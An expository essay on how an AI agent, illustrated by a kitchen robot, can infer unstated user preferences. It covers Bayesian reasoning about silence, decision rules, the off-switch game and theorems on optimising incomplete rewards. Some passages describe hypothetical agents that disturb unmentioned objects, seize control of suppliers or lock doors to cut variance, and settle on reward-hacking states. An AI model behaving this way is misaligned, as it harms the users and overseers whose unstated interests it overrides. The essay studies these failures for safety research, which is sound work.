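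System Z has another drawback, which Boutilier acknowledges. Suppose the user ideally wants the floor clean and ideally wants the papers filed. System Z puts outcomes with both in the top rank and all other outcomes together in the rank below. If a stain makes it impossible to clean the floor, the robot no longer has a reason to file the papers. An all-else-equal reading avoids this problem because the user still prefers filed papers to binned papers when the floor is dirty. Boutilier mentions modified versions of System Z that count how many preferences an outcome violates, but these also assume that the user has no preferences beyond the stated ones.

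Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Reasoning With Various Kinds of Preferences*, treat the two rules as optimistic and pessimistic. An optimistic agent computes the least specific ranking, and a pessimistic agent computes the most specific one. The same attitudes apply to the meaning of a preference statement. "Filing is better than binning" could mean that the best outcome with filing beats the best outcome with binning, or that the worst outcome with filing beats the worst with binning.

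Some combinations of meaning and rule don't give a single ranking. Suppose there are two ways to file the papers, in a drawer or in a box, and the statement means that the best way of filing beats binning. Ranking everything as high as possible puts both the drawer and the box at the top. Ranking everything as low as possible gives two possible rankings, because raising either one above binning satisfies the statement. Kaci and van der Torre distinguish sixteen kinds of preference statement and show that each rule gives a unique ranking for eight of them. Some kinds work with both rules and some with neither. A designer can use this result to check when each rule is well defined, but not whether the user would rank scanning level with filing or with binning.

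### Ranges of utilities and probabilities

A utility function can express the same choices by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes more. If filing has utility 1, binning has utility 0 and scanning has utility t, the five rankings in the table correspond to t > 1, t = 1, 0 < t < 1, t = 0 and t < 0. The minimal-specificity rule sets t to 1, and the maximal-specificity rule sets it to 0. An open-world robot keeps every value of t, and so keeps every utility function that agrees with what the user said.

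As Cailloux and Destercke report, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) represent incomplete preferences over gambles with a set of utility functions. One gamble is better than another if its expected utility is higher according to every function in the set. This allows some comparisons that involve scanning even though t is unknown. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot scans the papers. Under plan A it files them if it doesn't scan them, and under plan B it bins them. The difference in expected utility is

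(½ · 1 + ½ · t) − (½ · 0 + ½ · t) = ½.

Plan A is therefore better for every value of t. Whether scanning is better than filing depends on t, because the difference in their utilities changes sign at t = 1. To choose between them, the robot needs a rule for deciding under a set of utilities, such as preparing for the worst case.

A set of utilities gives the possible values of t but not their probabilities, so it is not a prior. It also doesn't show whether the person finds two options incomparable or the agent just hasn't learned which one they prefer. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok use the set to describe one person whose preferences are incomplete. Other researchers apply the same test, agreement among all the candidates, when they assume a person may have a complete ranking that the agent has only partly learned. If the ranking is complete, further answers could in principle narrow the set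 to a single function, up to the choice of scale, but if the preferences are incomplete, some of the spread would remain however many questions the agent asked.

*Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2016) describes a similar method for databases. A probabilistic database stores a probability with each fact, and under the closed-world assumption every fact it omits has probability zero. The paper's method instead allows an omitted fact any probability from zero to a fixed ceiling, so the answer to a query is a range of probabilities.

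Suppose the robot wants to move the papers, a rug and a stool, and its database lists no objection to any of them. A designer sets the ceiling on the probability of an objection to each move at 0.3. If the objections are independent, the probability that the user objects to at least one of the three moves lies between 0 and 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. Under the closed-world assumption, it is 0. The upper bound rises with each unlisted object, so rearranging a whole room carries a higher possible risk of an objection than moving one stool. But the ceiling is also an assumption. Setting it to 0 restores the closed-world assumption, and setting it to 1 means the robot learns nothing from the lack of a listed objection.

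### Features the agent cannot name

In all these methods, the robot can describe scanning, but sometimes the difference that matters is one it cannot describe. Suppose the user has sorted the papers in an order that only they understand, and the robot has no feature for that order. The robot cannot distinguish filing the papers in order from filing them shuffled, so it has no missing comparison to fill in.

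Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, study agents who are unaware of some properties of objects. One of their axioms requires an agent to value two objects equally if they match in every respect the agent is aware of. They propose the axiom for agents who trade on their own behalf. If a robot that serves someone else followed it and were unaware of the papers' order, the robot would value the sorted and shuffled papers equally, just as if it had a feature for the order with a weight of zero.

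This resembles a closed-world assumption, but Reiter's covers only statements that a system can form. A robot without a word for the order cannot form the statement "the user cares about the order" until it extends its list of features.

The axiom still lets the robot value two objects differently when it cannot define the difference, because Halpern and Piermont distinguish properties from concepts. Someone who has read a magazine article about quantum computers may have the concept without knowing which property makes a computer quantum. That person may still value a quantum computer more than an ordinary one, because they are aware of a difference between the two. A stricter axiom rules this out by making value depend only on properties the agent is aware of. A weaker one allows an agent to value two objects differently even when it cannot express any difference between them. Halpern and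 Piermont point out that people do this when they buy a stock because others are buying it, assuming it has some good quality they don't know about.

In the kitchen, the user could supply a concept by saying, "Keep them in my order." Under the main axiom, even without knowing what the order is, the robot could then value filing the papers in that order more than filing them shuffled, and could act on this by lifting the stack in one piece. Under the stricter axiom, it would still give the two outcomes the same value, because it could not name the property that makes the order the user's.

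## What can an agent infer from a preference nobody stated?

The user talked about the kitchen and did not mention the papers. The robot can treat that silence as evidence that the user doesn't mind, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the user would have been to say something if they did.

Let the robot's prior that the user minds it moving the papers be 0.3. Let m be the chance that a user who minds would have said so, and assume for now that a user who does not mind says nothing. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on evidence, the probability that a silent user minds is

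P(minds | silence) = 0.3(1 − m) / (0.3(1 − m) + 0.7).

If 30 of 100 users mind and m is 0.9, 27 of the 30 speak up, and the other 3 stay silent along with the 70 who don't mind. The chance that a silent user minds is 3 in 73, or about 0.04. If m is 0.2, only 6 speak up, so 24 of the 94 silent users mind, or about 0.26.

If m is 1, everyone who minds speaks up, which gives the closed-world conclusion that no silent user minds. If m is 0, silence is no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.3. Two designers who disagree about whether the robot should assume that the papers don't matter may therefore disagree about m, or about the prior, which the formula takes as given, or about both.

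Even a high m, the probability that a user who minds something would say so, does not quite justify a closed-world assumption. Suppose the room contains 20 unmentioned objects, each with a 0.3 prior probability that the user minds and an m of 0.9, and the user's feelings about each are independent. If a robot takes the user's silence to mean "no objection" for all 20, the chance that it is wrong about at least one is 1 − (70/73)²⁰, or about 0.57.

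The formula also changes if users who don't mind sometimes say so. Suppose half of them would tell the robot to move whatever it likes, and m is 0.2. Then 24 users who mind stay silent, as do 35 who don't mind, and the probability that a silent user objects rises to 24 in 59, or about 0.41. Silence is evidence against an objection only when people who mind are more likely to speak up than people who don't mind.

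### The case for reading silence as absence

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people interpret one another on the assumption that speakers are cooperative. Under his maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. A user who wants the papers on the floor left alone, and knows that the robot is about to clean there, has information the robot needs. Withholding it would break the first part of the maxim, so if the user says nothing, a robot that assumes the user is cooperative can infer that the user has no such wish.

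Linguists call a related inference exhaustive interpretation. The listener in W3C's example made this inference when he was told only about Fred's two brothers and concluded that Fred has no sisters. Katrin Schulz and Robert van Rooij have formalised exhaustive interpretation with circumscription, the same method used to interpret a robot's list of objections as containing no more than it has to.

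The kitchen instruction is a good candidate for an exhaustive reading because the user made an exception for the vase. The inference would be stronger, with m close to 1, if the robot had asked, "Is there anything I should leave alone?" and the user had looked around the room and answered, "Just the vase."

Boutilier also points out that users would find it a burden to list everything they are indifferent to. The value of m depends partly on what users believe about the robot. If they know it will move anything they haven't mentioned, they have a reason to mention what they care about, which raises m and makes the robot's assumption more accurate. If they expect it to check first, they can say less.

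But the Gricean inference takes two steps. The robot can first conclude from the silence that the user was not in a position to say "I mind about the papers". To conclude that the user does not mind, it must also assume that the user had considered the matter and reached a view. Someone who names Fred's brothers probably knows whether he has sisters, but a user may well have no view about papers they haven't thought about. In that case, the robot knows of no objection but still can't conclude that there is none.

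### Why people leave things out

A user who calls out an instruction while running for a bus has no time to list exceptions, so m is low for everything in the room. The robot may be able to detect this, since a hurried sentence looks different from a careful list.

A user can also fail to foresee the problem. If someone put the papers down after the user left, m is 0 for the papers, however carefully the user spoke. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) describes the same difficulty in data about people's choices. The data include a comparison between two items only if both were available to the person, or the person encountered or considered both. As a result, highly visible items appear in too many comparisons, and comparisons with obscure items are systematically missing. Designers of reward functions also fail to foresee some situations. Inverse reward design is meant to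 allow for this by interpreting a stated reward in light of the situations its designer had in mind.

The robot often won't know whether the user saw the papers. It can then multiply the chance that the user saw them by the chance that a user who saw them and minded would have said so. If these chances are 0.5 and 0.9, m is 0.45, and the probability that a silent user minds is about 0.19.

The hardest case is a user who assumes that the robot has common sense. Hardly anyone tells a cleaner not to burn their papers, though nearly everyone would mind. Saying so would give the cleaner more information than they need, which the second part of Grice's maxim advises against. If the prior that the user minds is 0.99, and only one in a hundred people who mind would mention it, the probability that a silent user minds is still about 0.99. A robot therefore can't use a single value of m for everything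 the user left out. The value depends on the action as well as the object, and it may be lowest for the preferences that matter most.

Shah and colleagues give a related reason for silence, which is that people easily forget to state preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. The user does not think to say that the papers should stay dry, because they are dry.

### Goals the user thinks are unavoidable

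Users sometimes leave a wish unstated because they believe the agent will satisfy it whatever it does. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks an agent for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects a walk through the city centre, which they want to see. They don't mention the city centre because, as far as they know, every route goes through it. The agent, which knows about the metro and about roadworks on some streets, sends them by metro.

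In this example m is close to 0 because of what the tourist believes about the city. Similarly, a kitchen user might think that the robot has no arms and can only steer around the papers, and so see no need to tell it not to pick them up.

Tulli and colleagues use this to find out what a user may have left unsaid. They define a bottleneck as a state that every path to the goal passes through. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the user's model of the task that the user also wants the agent to visit. The agent starts with a set of models that the user might have and collects the bottlenecks in each. It then works out which combinations of these states it can visit on the way to the goal. If it can visit all of them, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it asks the user about particular states until it finds a plan that covers every implicit subgoal or establishes that none exists.

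The agent asks first about the bottlenecks it cannot reach under any plan. Tulli and colleagues prove that, given their assumptions, this order minimizes the expected number of questions. In simulated grids of 64 squares, their agent needed an average of 3.2 questions in three of the four kinds of environment, compared with 11.6 for an agent that asked about every bottleneck. In the fourth, a layout of four rooms, both agents needed 3.2.

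They also ran a study in which 54 people each compared two robots in either an office or a tour-guide scenario. In the office scenario, participants wanted coffee made from the dark roast beans on a shelf. They had reason to think the robot couldn't get into the fridge or pantry where the light roast was, so they would not have thought to specify the beans. One robot asked a single question about a critical bottleneck. The other asked about every possible location or action, which took 5 questions in the office scenario and 22 in the tour-guide scenario. Overall, 68.5 percent said they would rather buy the robot that asked one question. The preference was statistically significant for the tour guide (20 of 28 people) but not for the office assistant (17 of 26).

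These results concern which robot people would buy, so they don't show how often the method identifies a real user's unstated goals. The proofs assume that users always answer correctly, and that the user's model and the agent's contain the same states and differ only in how actions lead from one state to another. A robot that cannot represent the order of the papers could not find a bottleneck that involves that order. The method also doesn't cover preferences that go unstated for other reasons, such as haste.

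### Evidence in the surroundings

The robot can also learn from the room itself, because what the user did there before the robot arrived affected how the room looks now. Shah and colleagues' method searches for the preferences that would make the room's present state a likely result of the user's past behaviour.

The robot starts with a model of what each action does, and assumes that Alice, the simulated user, has been acting in the room for T steps. It treats her as a person who usually chooses actions that serve her preferences, but who chooses almost at random when there is little to gain. For each possible set of reward weights θ, it considers every history that could have led to the present state s₀ and adds up their probabilities. It then picks the weights that make this total largest:

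θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ).

Finally, it adds these weights to a multiple of the weights in the reward Alice stated, and plans its actions using the sum.

In one test, Alice told the robot to go to a purple door and did not mention an intact vase in the way. If she had not cared about vases, she might well have walked into this one while moving around the room. The robot therefore inferred a penalty for broken vases and went around the vase. It also wrongly inferred that Alice slightly liked carpets, because most routes to her own destination crossed them.

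In another test, the robot had no stated task. The room had apple trees and a basket, which had been empty when Alice started and now held two apples. The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and began picking them, while under the two policies that penalised side effects it left the apples on the trees. Shah and colleagues do not claim that this is always desirable, because a robot that infers tasks may carry them out instead of the one it was given.

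The method failed in a room where the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken but on the robot's route. Alice would have left this vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was no evidence of her preferences. The robot gave broken vases a weight near zero and broke the vase. It did better when it did not know where Alice had started. Some of the possible starting points would have taken her past the vase, so the robot counted the intact vase as evidence that she cared about it and avoided it.

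A simplified version of this reasoning for the papers mirrors the silence formula. Let b be the chance that a user who doesn't mind would have disturbed the papers by now, and assume that a user who minds would have left them alone. If the papers are still in place, then

P(minds | undisturbed) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − b)).

If the stack has lain in a busy kitchen for a week, b might be 0.8, and the probability that the user minds rises from 0.3 to about 0.68. If someone put the papers down a minute ago, b is close to 0 and the probability hardly changes, as with the faraway vase.

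The robot can combine this with the user's silence. If b is 0.8 and m is 0.2, and the two kinds of evidence are independent given whether the user minds, the probability of an objection is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. If m is 0.9 instead, the probability is about 0.18. So a user's silence can outweigh a week of undisturbed papers only if the user would very probably have spoken up.

Shah and colleagues found that when the robot overestimated how long Alice had been in the room, it still inferred correctly what it should not do, because a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that someone is taking care of it. But it became worse at inferring that she wanted apples, because someone who has picked only two in 100 steps can't want them very much. When the robot underestimated the time, it remained unsure of her preferences in general.

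The method also cannot detect preferences that the world satisfies without anyone's help. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but their actions haven't kept it there, so a robot using the method would not infer the preference. A kitchen user's wish to keep papers dry may be just as hard to detect if the roof has never leaked.

### Unwatched programmes and products nobody offered

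Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products from past behaviour, have used large amounts of data to test different ways of handling unstated preferences. They can hide part of a person's record, or wait a week, and see which method best predicts what the person watches or buys.

Most systems that use star ratings for films ignore the films a person hasn't rated. This open-world treatment works because the ratings include dislikes as well as likes. Viewing records, however, contain only what people watched. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, argue that a system cannot learn from these positive entries alone. A model trained only on them could predict that everyone likes everything and still fit its training data perfectly.

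But a person may not have watched a programme because they disliked it, didn't know about it or weren't at home. Hu and colleagues therefore count an unwatched programme as "no preference", but with low confidence. Let p be 1 if viewer u has watched programme i and 0 otherwise, and let p̂ be the model's prediction. Leaving aside a term that discourages extreme values, the model minimises

Σ c(p − p̂)²,

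where the sum runs over all pairs of viewers and programmes, and c is the confidence in each entry. An unwatched programme gets the minimum confidence, and c rises with the amount someone has watched. An error about an unwatched programme therefore costs the model less than an error about a favourite.

Hu and colleagues tested the model on four weeks of records from about 300,000 television set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes. The model predicted what people would watch in the fifth week, excluding programmes they had already seen. It ranked all the programmes for each viewer, and its score was the average position of those the viewer then watched, with 0 percent being the top of the list. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

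| Method | Average position of watched programmes |
|---|---|
| Most popular programmes first | 16.46% |
| Programmes similar to those already watched | 10.74% |
| Unwatched counts as "no preference", equal confidence throughout | 10.49% |
| Unwatched counts as "no preference", with low confidence | 8.56% |

The last two rows come from models of the same size, so the comparison is fair. But the confidence levels also differ between programmes someone watched once and those they watched often, and some of the improvement may come from that. Hu and colleagues did not test a model that skipped unwatched programmes.

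Rong Pan and colleagues, in *One-Class Collaborative Filtering* (2008), compared the two extremes of treating missing entries as dislikes and treating them as unknown, and proposed methods in between. *Turning Noise into Value* (2025) credits it as one of the first papers to treat unobserved entries as negative examples with a lower weight.

*Unbiased Collaborative Filtering with Fair Sampling* (2025) models an interaction as something that happens only if a person has seen an item and likes it. The chance that someone who would like an item has seen it then plays the same role as m in the silence formula. That chance tends to be higher for popular items and active users. If a keen viewer has never watched the most popular programme on television, they probably don't want to. Their failure to watch an obscure documentary is much weaker evidence that they don't want to watch it.

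Recent results suggest that a model needs to estimate which assumed dislikes are doubtful, as well as make a general allowance for mistaken ones. *Correct and Weight* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the items a person has not interacted with as a mixture of ones they would like and ones they would not. Its correction estimates how much the liked items contribute and subtracts it. Its weighting gives an assumed dislike less influence when the model predicts that the person would like the item. On a set of Amazon reviews of health products, the ranking score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.1235 with a standard method, 0.1243 with the correction alone, 0.1279 with the weighting alone, and 0.1454 with both. The correction improved the score by only 0.0008 on its own, but by 0.0175 when added to the weighting.

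Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, distinguish two kinds of missing purchases in business data. If a company offers a customer a product and the customer does not buy it within 30 days, they count this as an observed negative outcome. If the company never offered the product, they count the outcome as unknown. They use the observed outcomes to find groups of customers who seldom buy a given product, such as those with low account balances and small direct deposits. They then guess that other customers in the same group would not want it either. A model trained on these guesses scored 12.5 percent higher on a standard measure of prediction than one trained on randomly chosen missing entries. The data are private. A customer may also decline a product they would like but can't afford, so the result concerns purchases more than preferences.

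A household robot cannot compare its user with many others unless it shares data with other robots, but it can keep track of whether a silent user saw what it did. If the user watched it move some papers last week and said nothing, the robot has observed their response to that move. If it moved the papers and put them back while the user was out, the user's silence is no evidence about whether they mind.

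## How does each assumption change the agent's default choice?

What the robot should do about the papers depends on how much there is to gain or lose, as well as on how likely the user is to mind. Suppose a clean floor is worth 10 points, and moving papers that the user wanted left alone subtracts 20, the same as disturbing the vase. Going round the stack leaves a patch of floor dirty, so the result is worth 8. The robot can also ask first, which subtracts 0.5 for the interruption, and then move the papers if the user doesn't mind or go round them if the user does.

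| Option | User doesn't mind | User minds |
|---|---|---|
| Move the papers | 10 | −10 |
| Go round them | 8 | 8 |
| Ask first | 9.5 | 7.5 |

These numbers are invented, like the earlier weights. A robot that makes the closed-world assumption uses only the middle column, where moving the papers scores highest, so it moves them. A robot with a default prohibition uses only the last column and goes around the papers. Neither robot asks, because asking would lower its score by 0.5 and it believes it already knows the answer.

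A robot that makes the open-world assumption keeps both columns. Moving is best in one and going round is best in the other, so the robot needs another rule to choose between the two actions.

### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

Let p be the probability that the user minds. Three common rules score the options as follows.

| Option | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
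| Move the papers | 10 − 20p | −10 | 18 |
| Go round them | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Ask first | 9.5 − 2p | 7.5 | 0.5 |

A robot that maximises expected value moves the papers if p is below 1/36 (about 3 percent), asks if p is between 1/36 and 3/4, and goes round them if p is above 3/4. At either extreme, the answer is too predictable to justify losing 0.5 points by asking. The range for moving is much narrower than the range for going round because moving papers that matter is 18 points worse than going round them, while an unnecessary detour loses only 2 points.

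If the robot cannot ask the user, it moves the papers whenever p is below 1/10. At p = 0.05, then, it moves them, although it would ask if it could.

With a prior of 0.3 that the user minds, the silence formula gives a probability below the 1/36 threshold only if a user who minds would have said so more than 14 times in 15. If they would have said so 9 times in 10, the probability is still about 4 percent, and the robot should ask. The requirement depends on the stakes. If moving the papers would only annoy the user slightly, a loss of 3 points instead of 20, the robot could move them at any p below 1/2 and would need no evidence from silence. If the papers were irreplaceable and the loss were 200, a user who minds would have to speak up more than 99 times in 100 before the robot could move them without asking.

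If the penalty for asking is more than 1.8 points, perhaps because the user is asleep, asking is not the best option in expectation for any value of p.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible result is best. Here that is going round the papers, whose worst result is 8, against 7.5 for asking. A maximin robot would not ask even if asking lowered the result only slightly, because in the worst case the user minds and the robot goes round the papers, which it could have done without asking. It would make the same choice even if it were 99.99 percent sure that the user didn't mind, because maximin ignores probabilities.

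Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities either, but it compares each result with the best the robot could have achieved. In *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, Hyafil and Boutilier (2012) define it for a system that knows only that a user's utility function lies in some set. The regret of a decision is the loss from taking it instead of the best decision for the user's true utility function. The system chooses the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest. The robot's best score is 10 if the user doesn't mind and 8 if the user does. Moving the papers could have a regret of 18 and going round them a regret of 2, but asking has a regret of 0.5 in either case, so the robot asks.

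The two rules differ because maximin ignores the dirty patch that going round the papers leaves for a user who wouldn't have minded. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply both rules to sequences of decisions and find maximin the more conservative. They credit minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. It appeals to them because it guarantees a limit on how much better any other policy could do. If a policy's largest regret is 2, that limit is 2, whichever of the possible rewards is the true one.

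On 20 small, randomly generated problems, Regan and Boutilier's regret-minimising policies came much closer than the maximin policies to the best policy for the true reward. But the program was also asking questions about the reward as it went along, and minimising regret led it to more informative ones, so the results don't isolate the rule's effect on a single decision.

Minimax regret can also recommend a question that isn't worth asking. If asking reduces the outcome's value by 1.9, it has a regret of 1.9 in both cases, which is less than the regret of 2 for going round. The robot therefore asks, even though asking doesn't have the highest expected value for any p.

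### Why uncertainty may change nothing

Now suppose the robot also considers that the user might welcome the move, perhaps because they have been meaning to clear the papers away. It thinks the user is equally likely to lose 20 points from the move or to gain 20. Moving the papers is then worth −10 or 30, an average of 10, while going round them is still worth 8. If the robot maximises expected value and cannot ask, it moves the papers, just as it would under the closed-world assumption.

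In the weighted-sum reward, the robot's uncertainty about the papers affects the expected score only through E[w], the average of the unknown weight w under the robot's prior. Here E[w] is zero, so the term for the papers disappears. It would also disappear if the user might gain or lose 2,000. A designer who adds a term for the papers and centres its weight on zero represents the uncertainty correctly but does not change what the robot does.

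If an agent is unsure which reward function is right and cannot learn more about the reward, it behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this equivalence as well known.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, repeats the point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and stresses that the equivalence fails if further evidence may arrive. He also writes, citing Shah and colleagues, that a robot will generally be "minimally invasive" to avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. But in Shah and colleagues' simulated rooms, the robot's caution came from evidence about Alice. Where it had no such evidence, as with the vase far from her usual routes, its uncertainty did not protect the vase.

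### Where caution comes from

Tilting the robot's prior towards harm can make it more cautious. Suppose the user must still either lose 20 or gain 20. If the robot can't ask, it goes round the papers once the probability of a loss exceeds 55 percent, so a small tilt is enough. Amodei and colleagues suggest a harm-tilted prior and expect it to discourage an agent from having large effects on its environment.

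They also note that the designer has to choose a baseline from which to measure change. Doing nothing can be a poor baseline because stopping suddenly has effects of its own, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Similarly, a kitchen robot that has already picked up the papers would still affect them by letting go. Amodei and colleagues suggest using a cautious policy already known to be reliable instead.

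Another way is to make the robot averse to risk. If it counts negative results twice, the −10 becomes −20, and moving the papers is worth an average of 5 instead of 10. The robot then goes round them, even though its beliefs about the user haven't changed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) combines uncertainty with risk aversion. Its agent infers which rewards the designer might have meant and plans cautiously across them. Without the cautious planning, the uncertainty would affect the agent's actions only through the average reward.

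*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, including maximising the worst-case reward and comparing each state's reward with that of some reference features. A robot can apply the worst case to each state separately or to a whole course of action. Suppose it knows that the user dislikes having the papers in only one of two places, the floor or the table, but is unsure which. If it takes the worst case state by state, it assumes the user dislikes the floor while the papers are there and the table once they have moved, even though no user it considers possible has both preferences. Regan and Boutilier reject a step-by-step calculation of minimax regret for a similar reason, since it would let an imaginary adversary choose a new reward at every stage.

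The robot can also become cautious because it has a chance to learn. If the user is equally likely to gain or lose 20 and the robot can ask, it gets 30 half the time by moving the papers and 8 half the time by going round them. After paying 0.5 for the question, it expects

½ · 30 + ½ · 8 − 0.5 = 18.5,

against 10 for moving the papers without asking. The same robot that behaved like a closed-world agent now asks, although neither its prior nor its attitude to risk has changed.

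The off-switch game gives a general formula for the value of asking. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let U be what the action is worth to the person compared with having the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person always makes the better choice for themselves, waiting improves on the robot's best alternative by

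min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}.

The first quantity is the benefit the robot would miss by never taking the action, and the second is the harm it would do by always taking it. Waiting is therefore valuable whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

In the kitchen example, going round the papers corresponds to switching off. When the user might gain or lose 20, U is 22 or −18 with equal probability. The two quantities are 11 and 9, so asking is worth 9 before its cost of 0.5 and 8.5 after it, which is the difference between 18.5 and 10. In the original decision, U is −18 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so asking is worth the smaller of 2(1 − p) and 18p. This exceeds the cost exactly when p is between 1/36 and 3/4. A robot that makes the closed-world assumption takes p to be 0, so it assigns no value to asking.

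The formula assumes that the person chooses correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch. In the original kitchen decision, suppose p is 0.3 and the user, half listening, sometimes gives the wrong answer. If the robot always does what the user says, asking is better than going round the papers only if fewer than about 13 percent of the answers are wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

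### What optimisation does to an omitted feature

A robot that is indifferent to the papers has no reason to move them unless doing so helps with its task. If they were on a high shelf, moving them wouldn't help with the floor, so the robot would probably leave them there. But when disturbing something does help, Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. In the worked decision, a closed-world robot gains 2 points by moving the papers instead of going round them. It would still move them to gain 0.02, whether the user stood to lose 20 points or 20,000, because its score doesn't include the user's loss.

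*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) makes the stronger claim that a system optimising many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose the designer also rewards the robot for finishing quickly. The reward doesn't include how fast it handles the papers, but handling them faster lets it finish sooner. The best speed is therefore the highest its motors allow, and the robot ends up flinging the papers across the room. The word "often" matters because the system has no reason to push a variable in any direction if that variable doesn't affect the objective.

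*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's claim holds when the objective has an ordinary target. If an AI system gets more reward for every extra widget it makes, it benefits from controlling as much of the world as possible. If its target is 15 widgets and an efficient production method already makes 15, it seems to have no reason to go further. But the post argues that random events would sometimes push production above or below 15. If v is the number of widgets and the system loses (v − 15)² points for missing the target, its expected loss is

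var(v) + (E[v] − 15)².

The efficient method makes the second term zero. To reduce the first, the system has to make production unusually steady, perhaps by building excess capacity or taking control of its suppliers.

A robot rewarded for keeping the floor at the same level of cleanliness all day has a reason to lock the kitchen door, because people drop crumbs at unpredictable times and a locked door would stop them. A robot that earns 10 points for cleaning the floor once has little reason to do this. Whether a real robot would find this solution depends on what it can do and how widely it searches, which the formula does not cover.

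*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the concern about omitted features as a theorem. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's reward depends on only J of them, where J < L. Each attribute has a minimum, and the person always prefers more of it. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot keeps changing the world until its reward reaches a maximum or, if there is no maximum, keeps increasing its reward without limit.

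Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its reward, and score higher, so the state would not be final. They point out that the person may still gain more from the attributes in the reward than they lose from the omitted ones.

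Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best the designer can get is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system rewarded for the sum of revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the designer's total rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly as the system takes more from the attributes omitted from its reward.

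In this version of the example, the loss is limited because nothing falls below zero. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which there is no such limit. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the incomplete reward will eventually bring the person down to that level or below if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete reward of the kind they consider exactly when the achievable states above any given utility form a compact set. Compactness here roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or undesirable. One set of conditions that guarantees compactness includes diminishing returns, where each further unit of resource spent on an attribute brings less benefit, tending towards none.

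Giving a feature slightly the wrong weight can also cause serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that moves between an ordinary state, a goal with a large reward, and a stepping stone towards that goal with a true reward of −1. The paper shows that if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent's reward function gives even a little credit for the stepping stone, the best policy under that function is to stay on the stepping stone. Going on to the goal would commit the agent to a long spell in the ordinary state, which lowers its average reward. In the kitchen, a designer might give the robot some credit for having the papers out of the way, as a step towards a clean floor. If cleaning interrupted that credit for long enough, the robot could score more by keeping the floor clear of papers and leaving it dirty.

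Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider how to prevent the loss. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in its reward is a real gain for the person, but the designer would need a way to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. If the person instead plans for the worst possible robot, the maximin solution is to switch it off immediately, because it might otherwise cut an omitted attribute drastically for a negligible gain in its reward. The kitchen robot has a better worst case because going round the papers guarantees 8.

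A less pessimistic result holds if the robot reduces omitted attributes only when this serves its reward, and if the person can revise the reward at regular intervals. If the reward covers the attributes the person currently cares about most, the person is sure to gain from small changes. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to revise the reward in time.

### Do the theorem's assumptions hold for the papers?

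The theorem assumes that the person cares about every omitted attribute, but the robot doesn't know whether the user cares about the papers. If the user doesn't mind where they are, reducing "papers undisturbed" to its minimum does no harm, and if the user wants them gone, it helps. The theorem therefore describes the harm that can follow if the user has an unstated preference and the reward omits it, but it gives the robot no evidence that the user has one.

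The assumption about limited resources fits a stack of papers on the floor, because the robot can't clean under the papers without moving them. It fits a stack on the table less well, because that stack takes up no floor space and the robot usually gains nothing by disturbing it. Cleaning the floor and keeping the stack neat can still compete for time if the robot has to lift the table to clean under it, since squaring up the papers afterwards takes a minute that it could spend mopping.

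The model's reward also always rises with more of a mentioned attribute, so the robot has never done enough. The kitchen reward, by contrast, stops rising at 10, when the floor is clean. The robot then has no reason to do anything more to the papers, although it may already have put them in the bin.

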